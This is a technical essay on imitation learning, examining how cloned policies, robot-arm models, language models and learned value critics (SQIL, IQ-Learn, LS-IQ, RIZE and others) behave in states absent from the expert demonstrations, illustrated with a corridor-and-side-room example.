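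Kang, Setlur and colleagues show how the choice of training target can make the default safer. They let an image classifier abstain, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that has reverted to the averages abstains. In their tests, this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A second network learned the best option directly, as a cloned policy would. It almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the best option when the right answer is known and so never appeared in the training labels. Similarly, if the corridor robot has a button for calling a human, and the expert never had to press it, the default gives the button a probability of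 zero.

### Cars that stayed stopped

Cloned driving policies provide an early example of something like a default action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of recordings of a computer-controlled expert in one town of a driving simulator, then tested them there and in a second town. Some of the cars stopped and didn't start again. Codevilla and colleagues counted the runs that failed with the car standing still and off the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours did best overall.

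Reversion to a constant action is a poor explanation for the cars standing still. These policies were trained on absolute error, for which the best constant is the median action. The median throttle is zero only if the expert was off the throttle in at least half of the recordings. Even then, a policy that had reverted to it would release the throttle at any speed, whereas the cars had trouble specifically when they were already stopped.

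Codevilla and colleagues attribute the stopped car's failure to restart to a misleading correlation. During a 30-second wait at a red light, recorded at ten frames per second, the stationary expert stays stationary in 299 of the 300 frames. A policy that relies on the speedometer and ignores the light is wrong only in the frame where the light changes. Once such a policy stops the car, the speed stays at zero, so the policy keeps the car stopped. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied this kind of error more generally in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* and found that giving a cloned policy more information can make it drive worse. The stopped car's behavior is a limited kind of default, since it ignores the road but still depends on the speed.

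To weaken the shortcut, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also predict the car's speed, so that its image-processing layers had to detect visual signs of motion. In the new town and new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) took up the same problem four years later.

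The default depended partly on chance as well as on the recordings. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies whose training differed only in the random seed. In dense traffic in the new town, one crashed more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

### Robot arms that repeat a familiar motion

Many recent robot policies, called vision-language-action models, take a written instruction along with the camera images. Engineers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. When they made larger changes, models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time often failed completely. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was more than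 0.2 units from its usual place. The stronger π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units.

The arms' movements in these tests are more informative than the scores. When Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. An instruction of random letters led to almost the same motion as the real one.

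Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Three of them had the following success rates, in per cent:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
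| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with reworded instructions because it largely ignores them. Fei and colleagues found that, on one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

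Scores on these tests have since risen a lot. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on the LIBERO-Plus changes for a model fine-tuned on the official demonstrations, 2.1 points higher than π0.5. The new model's success rate was 96.2% with altered starting poses, which had reduced π0's to 6.6%. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene remain harder.

A higher score may only mean that the same motion works in more situations. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested this by making containers heavier without changing their shape. A milk carton, for example, went from 32 to 309 grams. Six models received a hint about the weight, either in words ("full carton of milk") or as visible contents such as coffee in a mug. Xu compared the first ten commands after the grasp, dividing the average difference between heavy and normal runs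 by the average difference between runs of the same kind. A ratio of 1 means that the weight changed the commands no more than repeating the run did. Most ratios were within 0.07 of 1.

The exceptions didn't adapt to weight either. A model called SmolVLA lifted "full" containers more slowly, but it slowed down just as much for "empty" ones, so it was responding to the new wording. Two other models lifted visibly full mugs and bowls faster than empty ones, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly. The training data probably explain much of this. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so its demonstrations contain no heavy and light versions of the same carton from which a policy could learn to lift them differently.

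### Constant output, memorised motion or confident error

The output driving these robot arms is not constant. The same command at every step would make an arm drift in one direction or hold still, whereas reaching for an absent bottle takes a long series of different commands in the right order. The policy is evidently responding to much of its input, including the table and the arm's own position, and the missing bottle changes too little of that input to alter the behavior. Under the mechanism that Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose, the features probably stay strong because most of the scene is familiar.

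In the side room, a robot with a constant output would go forward 80% of the time on every square, whatever is there. If the room looks like a part of the corridor where the expert swerved around a pillar, a robot that replays a memorised motion would swerve there too, even with no pillar there. Another robot might give "right" a probability of 99% on one square and "left" 99% on the next, because of how its network happens to respond to patterns on the walls. This would be the same kind of confident error seen in the altered digits.

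Success rates don't distinguish these three behaviours, because the robot stays in the room in every case. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. A constant output seems most likely in this condition, but any other useless motion would have given the same result. A proper test would record the action probabilities in many unfamiliar states and check whether they resemble one another and the overall action frequencies in the data, or instead resemble the expert's actions in the most similar recorded state. Xu's comparison of commands comes closest to this test, but it uses the normal scene as its reference rather than the average of the whole dataset. For now, the case for a constant default in cloned policies rests mainly on the analogy with classifiers.

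Policies that plan in chunks are harder to test. π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA plan 50 actions at a time and generate each plan from random noise, so that they can reproduce a whole distribution of motions. For such a policy, the best prediction that ignores the input is the distribution of all recorded chunks. An arm whose policy had fully reverted to that prediction would perform a random fragment of some demonstration, which could easily be mistaken for a memorised motion. Repeating the run should distinguish the two, because a reverted policy would draw a new fragment each time, while a memorised motion would recur. The arms in LIBERO-PRO kept going to the object's old position, which suggests memorisation.

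### Language models

A language model in its first stage of training is also a cloned policy. The text so far is the state, the next word or word fragment is the action, and the loss is cross-entropy, so the best constant prediction is the overall frequency of each word. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that models of 0.4 to 405 billion parameters store these frequencies along a single direction in their output layer. The frequencies strongly influence predictions at the start of a passage or in shuffled text, and less as coherent context builds up. Larger models generally rely on them less. Users usually see something more elaborate than a string of common words. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list facts about people who don't exist. Small models tended to repeat themselves, while larger ones invented more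 answers, with the invented share rising from about 15% in models below a billion parameters to over 30%. Fine-tuning can change how models respond to unfamiliar questions. When Kang, Wallace and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar new ones. Placing the same number of labels at random did not have this effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that invention persists because training and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Models can also give a typical answer when the prompt rules it out. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models from four developers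 on 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, including this one, and found error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

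## What a learned value function reports in an unfamiliar state

Value estimates do not generally fall to the lowest possible value in unfamiliar states. If the learner entered a state during training, the critic's estimate there depends mainly on how soon the learner returns to the expert's states, and it approaches the minimum only if the learner hardly ever returns. If neither the expert nor the learner entered the state, the training objective does not determine the estimate, which may be anywhere from low to high. In both cases, the estimate also depends heavily on how the method labels the expert's and the learner's steps and on what it assumes about the end of an episode.

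### Getting values from demonstrations without rewards

A cloned policy's network gives every action a score that seems to be a value, but the cloning loss doesn't constrain the general level of the scores. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. Two actions with scores of 5 and 3 get probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and scores of 105 and 103 would give the same probabilities. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) points out that cloning also ignores which state an action leads to, and that the scores may be arbitrary away from the demonstrations.

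Proper Q-values have to satisfy the Bellman equation, which needs a reward for every step, and these demonstrations contain none. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) supplies very simple ones. Each recorded expert step earns +1, and each step that the learner takes during training earns 0, whatever it achieves. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own runs. The critic minimises the squared difference between the two sides of

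$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $V$ is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value there, and it includes a small bonus for randomness. A step from the side room into the corridor earns 0 itself but leads to a state where the expert's actions earn +1. The critic therefore learns to value it above a step deeper into the room.

With these labels, even the corridor's value is below the top of the range. As the learner improves, more of its own steps look like the expert's, but their reward is still 0. When a step appears equally often in both halves of the batch, its average reward is 0.5. The corridor's value is then about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, ignoring the randomness bonus.

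In *IQ-Learn* (2021), Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues did away with the explicit reward. If we know the Q-values, we can turn the Bellman equation round and work out which reward they imply:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

This is the *implicit reward*. If a step forward has a Q-value of 60 and the next state is also worth 60, the implicit reward is 60 − 59.4 = 0.6. Training adjusts the Q-values so that the implicit reward is high on the expert's steps and low on the learner's, with a penalty on its square to stop it growing without limit. In the version that Garg and colleagues used for continuous control, the critic maximises

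$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r_Q]-\frac{c}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r_Q^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r_Q^2]\right)$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that this objective has labels hidden in it. For an expert step, completing the square gives

$$r_Q-\frac{c}{2}r_Q^2=\frac{1}{2c}-\frac{c}{2}\left(r_Q-\frac{1}{c}\right)^2$$

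so maximising the left side means pulling the implicit reward toward $1/c$. The same algebra pulls it toward $-1/c$ on the learner's steps. With $c=1$ the labels are +1 and −1, and with $c=0.5$ they are +2 and −2. The penalty's strength therefore sets the scale of all the Q-values, which is easy to miss when it looks like a minor tuning parameter.

A step that both the expert and the learner take gets a compromise. If $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the shares of the expert's and the learner's steps that consist of action $a$ in state $s$, the best implicit reward is

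$$r^{*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

With $c=1$, a step that only the learner takes gets a reward of −1, a step three times as common in the expert's data as in the learner's gets 0.5, and a step that both take equally often gets 0. Every reward lies between −1 and +1, so every correct Q-value lies between the boundary values of −100 and +100.

LS-IQ, the method that Al-Hafez and colleagues built on this result, uses the range in two ways. The first is *target clipping*. A critic usually learns from targets computed partly with a target network, which is a slowly updated copy of the critic. LS-IQ clips the target network's output to the range, so an estimate outside it can't spread through the Bellman equation. Clipping leaves values within the range unchanged.

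The second change does push values to a limit, but only for the expert's steps. If each of them earns the maximum reward forever, each must be worth $Q_{\max}$, so LS-IQ trains the critic on that number directly instead of using the next state's estimate (which is called *bootstrapping*). Leaving out episode ends, the loss is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max}\right)^2\right]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-r_{\min}-\gamma V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

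The fixed target helps because bootstrapping is slow to correct the general level of the values. Suppose a robot walks in a repeating cycle whose states should all be worth 100, but the critic values each at 50. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the bootstrapped target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, only half a point above the current estimate. Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that the fixed target biases the critic toward expert data and that they can justify it only by intuition. In their ablations, which switch off one component at a time, the fixed target improved performance significantly.

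### A side room the learner has visited

Let LS-IQ hold the corridor at +100, and let the learner take $n$ steps to get back there from the side room, each with a label of −1. The first of those steps is worth

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}0.99^{k}+0.99^{n}\times100=100\left(2\times0.99^{n}-1\right)$$

The middle column of this table gives the results. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with bootstrapped labels of +1 and −1 and a learner that now moves through the corridor just as the expert does. The implicit reward and the value in the corridor are then both 0.

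| Steps needed to return | Corridor held at +100 | Corridor worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −1 |
| 10 | 81 | −10 |
| 69 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 | −27 | −63 |
| 500 | −99 | −99 |
| never | −100 | −100 |

These figures are an idealised illustration, not measurements of a trained critic. Under LS-IQ, the learner's own steps in the corridor are also labelled −1, which would lower the corridor's value to about 98. The room's estimated value also depends on what the learner does there. Early in training, when the learner bumps into walls and rarely finds the door, the room's true value may be close to −100, and it should rise as the learner improves.

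Reddy and colleagues tested whether such training helps in states missing from the demonstrations, using a car-racing game in which every demonstration began with the car parallel to the track. They then trained learners with the car starting at right angles to the track. SQIL scored 375 on average, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for a cloned policy, which tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. When the car started parallel to the track, SQIL and the cloned policy both scored about 700.

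Their second test, a game in which a spacecraft has to land, isolates the effect of the learner's own experience. From a starting position that never occurred in the demonstrations, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time and a cloned policy 7%. When Reddy and colleagues left the learner's steps out of SQIL's training, its success rate from that position fell to 12%, about the same as for random actions, although it still reached 87% from the usual start. When they used steps collected by a random policy instead, the success rate was 47%. The learner evidently has to visit the kind of state it will later face. The tests measured only performance, so they don't show what values the critic assigned to the sideways car or the displaced spacecraft.

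Those numbers also depend on the labels, which need not be fixed. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, replaced them with two targets that change during training. One, $\lambda_E$, follows the average implicit reward on the expert's steps, and the other, $\lambda_\pi$, follows the average on the learner's. The best implicit reward becomes

$$R^{*}=\frac{1}{2c}\,\frac{d_E-d_\pi}{d_E+d_\pi}+\frac{d_E\lambda_E+d_\pi\lambda_\pi}{d_E+d_\pi}$$

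which always lies between the lower target minus $1/(2c)$ and the higher target plus $1/(2c)$. Karimi and Ebadzadeh start with $\lambda_E=10$ and $\lambda_\pi=5$. On their hardest walking task, where $c=0.5$, a step that only the learner takes would then have an implicit reward of 4, and a step that only the expert takes would have 11.

With those starting targets and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the side room forever would be worth +400, compared with −100 under LS-IQ. The corridor's value would still be higher under both critics, at up to 1,100 and 100 respectively. An engineer therefore can't tell from the sign or size of a single estimate whether the state is familiar, and has to compare the estimate with the same critic's values for the expert's states.

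Karimi and Ebadzadeh also plotted several critics' outputs during training. On a simulated humanoid and a robot hand that swings a hammer, the values from SQIL and IQ-Learn grew large and drifted. The values from LS-IQ, which has a range of −200 to +200, stayed bounded, and those for the expert's steps, the most familiar states, clustered near the top of that range. Karimi and Ebadzadeh attributed this to target clipping, though the fixed expert target would pull those values toward +200 anyway.

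Bounded values didn't guarantee good behaviour. Although Al-Hafez and colleagues had trained LS-IQ successfully on a slightly different version of the humanoid task, only RIZE solved the task in these tests. Karimi and Ebadzadeh stopped training after 300,000 steps, which may account for some of the difference. Their formula also describes a theoretical optimum that a trained network may not reach. RIZE's critic predicts the whole distribution of future rewards. When Karimi and Ebadzadeh replaced this critic with one that predicts only the average, the implicit rewards left the predicted range more often on the two hardest tasks.

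### What the end of an episode is worth

Suppose the side room has an open stairwell, and falling down it ends the episode. Reinforcement learning programs usually count all reward after the end as zero, so the fall is worth −1, the reward for one bad step. But the label −1 was meant to apply on every step the robot is away from the expert's states, and after the fall it never returns to them. If we model the end as an absorbing state that has a reward of −1 on every step, the fall is worth −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100.

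The value assigned to the end of an episode can reverse the critic's ranking of actions. With the corridor held at +100, a walk back that takes 70 steps or more is worth less than −1, so a critic that values the end at zero ranks falling down the stairs above walking back. If the fall is worth −100, any walk back is better. This error, called *termination bias*, is worse early in training, before the critic has learned that the corridor is valuable, because every path then looks like a long series of −1s that the fall would cut short. *Survival bias* is the reverse. If every step earns a positive reward and the end counts as zero, the agent gains by putting off the end, even when the expert finishes as fast as it can.

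Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced both biases in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert, and gives the learner a higher reward for steps with a higher $D$. Two common reward formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive, so the choice of formula fixes the reward's sign before the discriminator has learned anything.

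Their example has two squares and a goal. The expert goes from the first square to the second and then to the goal. A looping learner goes from the first square to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the step from the first square a $D$ of 1/2, because it makes up half of the steps in both runs. The step into the goal gets 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's. The step back gets 0. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, these three steps earn about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route adds up to about 1.78 and the loop to about 2.44, so the learner earns more by looping. The direct route would earn more only if the first step's reward were less than about 2% of the last step's.

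A biased reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so each step earned the same positive reward. The robot learned to stay upright and reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, outperforming behaviour cloning. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same kind of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

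Their remedy adds an explicit absorbing state after the end of each episode, in both the expert's and the learner's runs, and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it. With this change, the arm learned the task. But all endings share one absorbing state, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. In the corridor, reaching the far end and falling down the stairs would lead to the same state with the same learned reward.

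LS-IQ has no reward to learn, so it can calculate the end state's value directly as $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ after an expert's step and $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ after a learner's. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar calculation and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step, probably because their reward changed throughout training, while LS-IQ's reward labels are fixed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.1 in the end state's reward changes its calculated value by 10.

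In the toy task of Al-Hafez and colleagues, where touching the red area ends the episode, IQ-Learn handled the ending in a way that penalised contact too little, and the agent often failed to reach the goal. With the corrected value, it succeeded. In simulated walking, basic IQ-Learn also did worse on Hopper, Walker2d and a model of the Atlas humanoid, where falls are more likely to end an episode, than on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes almost always run to a fixed length. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that it penalised falling too little. LS-IQ matched or outperformed the other methods.

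In tests on a simulated humanoid, rewards were ±2, which limited values to ±200. With the end state valued correctly, the critic's estimate for steps that ended the episode went to −200, and the robot learned to walk. Without the correction, the average estimate for those steps stayed between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, the average value of ordinary steps was close to or below the value of falling, so the robot had little or no incentive to stay up. Removing target clipping as well made the values explode, though a few runs still did reasonably well.

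This is the clearest case of learned values going to the lower boundary in undemonstrated states, and it happened because the programmers put the boundary value into the training target. When the end was counted as zero instead, the same unfamiliar falls received values near the middle of the range, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the critic arrived at −200.

Oddly, LS-IQ's rule makes the value of an ending depend on who took the last step. If reaching the far end of the corridor ends the episode, the expert's last step gets a target of +100 and the learner's gets −100, the same as a fall. When both take the same last step equally often, the estimate settles around 0, which is still far above the estimate for the stairwell. But a learner that reaches the goal by a last step the expert never took gets no credit for arriving.

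Kim, Bae and colleagues (*RAPID*, 2025) had a different problem with this rule when they trained a drone to fly between obstacles at about 7 metres per second. Episodes ended at the goal or in a collision. With the usual maximum of +2, the drone received high rewards at end states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, and training was unstable. They lowered the end state's reward to 0 for the expert, kept −2 for the learner, and calculated the end state's value directly instead of bootstrapping it.

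In a simulated forest with one tree per 25 square metres and a goal 60 metres ahead, Kim and colleagues' drone flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for LS-IQ with bootstrapped end states and rewards of ±2. With one tree per 80 square metres, the distances were 64 and 40 metres. The comparison shows that the value of an ending can need adjusting for a particular task, even in a method designed to remove the bias. Because Kim and colleagues made both changes at once, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

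### A room that nobody has entered

No label applies to a state that neither the expert nor the learner has entered. Al-Hafez and colleagues remark in one of their proofs that the reward in such states can be anything, because it doesn't affect the objective. If the critic were a table with one entry per square and action, the entries for a locked room would keep their initial values. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so its estimate for the locked room changes as it trains on the corridor.

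The reward a model assigns to an unfamiliar state depends on what the model can represent. In the classic form of inverse reinforcement learning that Gleave and Toyer describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by an engineer, such as the distance to the nearest wall. A new room gets the same reward as any part of the corridor with the same features. This is a guess about the expert's aims, but it is easy to trace to the chosen features. A deep network learns its own features, so its guess is much harder to predict.

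The constant to which many networks revert on unfamiliar inputs gives one possible default value. To find it, suppose a critic must output a single number $q$ for every state and action. Half of its training data come from the expert and half from the learner, a target network supplies the next state's value, and no episode ever ends. With bootstrapped rewards of +1 and −1, the best constant satisfies

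$$q=\tfrac12(1+0.99q)+\tfrac12(-1+0.99q)=0.99q$$

so $q=0$, the exact middle of the range. With LS-IQ's fixed target for the expert's steps, the equation becomes

$$q=\tfrac12\times100+\tfrac12(-1+0.99q)$$

and $q$ is about 98. SQIL's labels of +1 and 0 would give 50, leaving out the bonus for randomness.

Neither LS-IQ nor SQIL includes such a calculation, and it is only an illustration, because a real critic need not revert to a constant. Still, it shows how much a change in the loss can matter. The methods that give 0 and 98 both pull the implicit reward toward the same two labels, and differ only in whether the expert's target is bootstrapped or fixed. With a default of 98, the locked room would score almost as high as the corridor and higher than a familiar side room ten steps from the door, which is worth 81, so the critic's output would give no warning.

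Suppose one in a hundred of the learner's steps is a fall that ends the episode and has a target of −100. With bootstrapped rewards, the best constant then drops from 0 to about −33, a pessimistic default but still far above −100. With LS-IQ's fixed target, it drops only from 98 to about 96. The drop is larger with bootstrapping because the lower constant in turn lowers nearly every other target, while half of LS-IQ's targets stay at 100.

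If training continues, a default value estimate that is too high partly corrects itself. The robot enters the room because its estimated value is high, earns −1 for each step there, and the estimate falls. This correction doesn't happen after training ends or if the learner never acts for itself.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup studied learning without such corrections in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) and called the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. The critic computes its target from the action that the current policy would take next. If that action doesn't appear in the recordings, the critic's value for it is a guess, and a policy that maximizes value tends to pick actions that the critic overestimates.

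For example, suppose all four actions on a square are really worth 50, but the critic has data only on the recorded one. If each of the other three estimates is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, at least one of them is too high seven times out of eight. The highest estimate is therefore 4.4 points too high on average, even though the individual errors average zero. If this happens on every later square, the Bellman equation adds the errors up to an overestimate of about 433, more than twice the width of the range.

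Value estimates can diverge even when the training data come from an expert. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on a million recorded steps by an expert, with the true rewards included. The algorithm soon selected actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed at the task. The quality of the recordings didn't help because they contained no examples of those other actions going badly.

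An agent can use a learned model of the world to simulate actions that are missing from the recorded data. Small errors in the model build up over long simulations, so engineers usually start from a recorded state and stop after a few steps. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in this approach. Some states can be reached only on the last simulated step. The critic's estimate for such a state is part of the training target for the step before, but no simulated step starts from that state, so the estimate itself never gets a target.

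Suppose each simulation lasts three steps, and the third square of the side room is three steps from the nearest recorded state. If the critic overvalues that square, the overestimate spreads back to the doorway and then to the corridor. The policy learns to head for the room, so more simulations end on the overvalued square, but none continues long enough to show that there is nothing there.

Existing methods failed completely when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, a change that should have helped if model errors were the main problem. These methods subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, which happens to hold down the values of many states at the edge. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes and nothing limits the overestimates. Target clipping would cap them at +100, but LS-IQ gives the expert's own states that same value.

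## Whether the agent can tell which action the expert would take

Whether a critic can guide the robot out of the side room depends on its action gap there. If the expert would take action $a_E$ in state $s$, the gap is

$$\Delta(s)=Q(s,a_E)-\max_{a\neq a_E}Q(s,a)$$

An agent recognises the expert's action if this number is positive. If it is negative, the agent ranks some other action higher, and if it is zero, the expert's action ties with at least one other.

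A critic that assigns the same default value to all four actions has a gap of zero, whether that value is 98, 0 or −100, so it gives the robot no guidance about which action to take. An agent that chooses at random among equally valued actions would take each with a probability of 25%, and one that always takes the highest value would follow any tiny numerical differences in the network's outputs. The default does matter one square earlier, in the corridor, where a value of −100 for the room gives the step through the doorway a very low value and creates a large gap. That gap doesn't help a robot that is already in the room.

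Recognising the expert's action is also different from recognising a familiar state. A critic could give +100 to every action in the corridor and −100 to every action in the side room. Its values would separate familiar from unfamiliar states perfectly, but there would be no action gap in either place, so a robot couldn't use them to choose an action. Another critic could give 81 to the best action and 77 to the others on every square of the building. A robot using it would act correctly everywhere, but nobody could tell from the values that the side room was missing from the demonstrations.

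### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Recordings from the corridor can't show which action is better in the side room, let alone by how much. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, studied the whole set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour, without picking one. Earlier work counted a reward as fitting only if it made the expert's action optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert earns the highest possible total reward from the usual starting states. They prove that a reward meets this condition exactly when no departure from the expert's path would increase that total, whatever the agent did afterwards. Whether a reward fits therefore doesn't depend on which action is best off the path.

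Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps. Reward A, which Lazzati and colleagues mention as a simple choice that always fits, is 0 for the expert's recorded actions and −1 for everything else. Reward B is 0 in the corridor, −100 for stepping through the doorway and +1 for every step inside the room. The expert collects 0 under both, and no other policy can collect more, because under B a robot that enters the room loses 100 and can gain at most 99 in the remaining steps. But a robot that is already in the room should leave at once under A and stay there under B.

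Reward A is −1 for every action in the room, so it doesn't show which action leads toward the door. The actions differ in value because of where they lead. Ten steps from the corridor, the right action gives a total reward of −10, and a step the wrong way gives −12. To work out these totals, the agent has to know the layout of the room, which recordings from the corridor don't show.

Lazzati and colleagues handle this missing knowledge by bounding the true set of rewards between a smaller set and a larger one. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under every layout consistent with the data, and the larger set contains those that fit under at least one. Reward A belongs to both. A reward of +1 for each step spent at the far end of the corridor belongs only to the larger set, because there might be a shortcut through the side room that is better than the expert's route. They prove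 that no method can learn tighter bounds from the same data. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets cautiously, so that with high probability the smaller one contains only rewards that truly fit and the larger one contains all of them.

Exploring the room would remove the doubt about shortcuts, but A and B would both still fit even if the robot had a complete map. Choosing between them requires either an expert who shows what to do in the room or an assumption.

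### A reward from the cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, make the assumption that the cloned policy is already optimal for the unknown reward, and then work out what the reward must be. Consider an agent that seeks high Q-values but pays a cost for straying from a reference policy $p$, called the *prior*. Its best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

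The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much straying costs, and $V$ is the smoothed maximum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Programs normally use this formula to turn values into a policy. Watson and colleagues run it backwards. Taking logarithms and replacing $Q$ by means of the Bellman equation gives

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]-V(s)$$

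The right-hand side is the unknown reward plus two terms that depend only on the states before and after the step. Over a whole run these extra terms cancel from one step to the next, apart from the one for the starting state, so they don't affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. The left-hand side can therefore stand in for the reward, and it contains nothing that an engineer with a cloned policy doesn't already have. Watson and colleagues call it the *coherent reward*:

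$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\left(\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid s)\right)$$

Suppose the prior is uniform over the four actions, the temperature is 1, and the cloned policy on some corridor square gives forward a probability of 0.85 and each other action 0.05. The reward for going forward is then log(0.85/0.25), or +1.22, and the reward for any other action is log(0.05/0.25), or −1.61. In the side room, the cloned policy is supposed to match the prior, so all four actions have a reward of log 1, or 0. By design, the reward is at least zero for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in demonstrated states, and zero for all actions in undemonstrated states. Watson and colleagues want it to be zero there because the data give no reason to prefer one action to another.

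The reward alone therefore doesn't distinguish between actions in the side room, so the critic has to distinguish them by their consequences. If a robot simply maximises the coherent reward, the corridor is worth 1.22/(1 − 0.99), or about 122. Ten steps away, the right action is worth 110.7 and a step the wrong way 108.5, a difference of 2.2. The critic can learn this difference if the robot has walked around the room during training. Without that experience or a model of the room, the critic has only zero rewards and whatever its network extrapolates.

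The temperature has to change between the two stages. If the agent trains on the coherent reward with the same prior and the same $\alpha$, the smoothed value of every state comes out as

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,e^{\tilde r(s,a)/\alpha}=\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)=0$$

in the corridor and the room alike. Going back to the corridor then gains nothing, and the best policy is the cloned one, which wanders at random in the room. Watson and colleagues therefore use a lower temperature for the second stage. At 0.5, the corridor in the example is worth about 54 if every action keeps the robot in it, and the robot again has a reason to return.

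### Making the policy undecided in unfamiliar places

If the cloned policy doesn't match the prior in the side room, the reward there is wrong. For example, the policy might revert to the overall action frequencies in the data, as many classifiers do on unfamiliar inputs, and assign 80% probability to forward and 4% to back. Walking deeper into the room would then earn +1.16 per step, almost as much as correct driving in the corridor, and stepping back would earn −1.83. A robot ten steps inside could collect 116 by pushing against the far wall forever, compared with 93 for backing out and continuing down the corridor. The action gap would be negative, and more training on this reward would make the robot more likely to stay.

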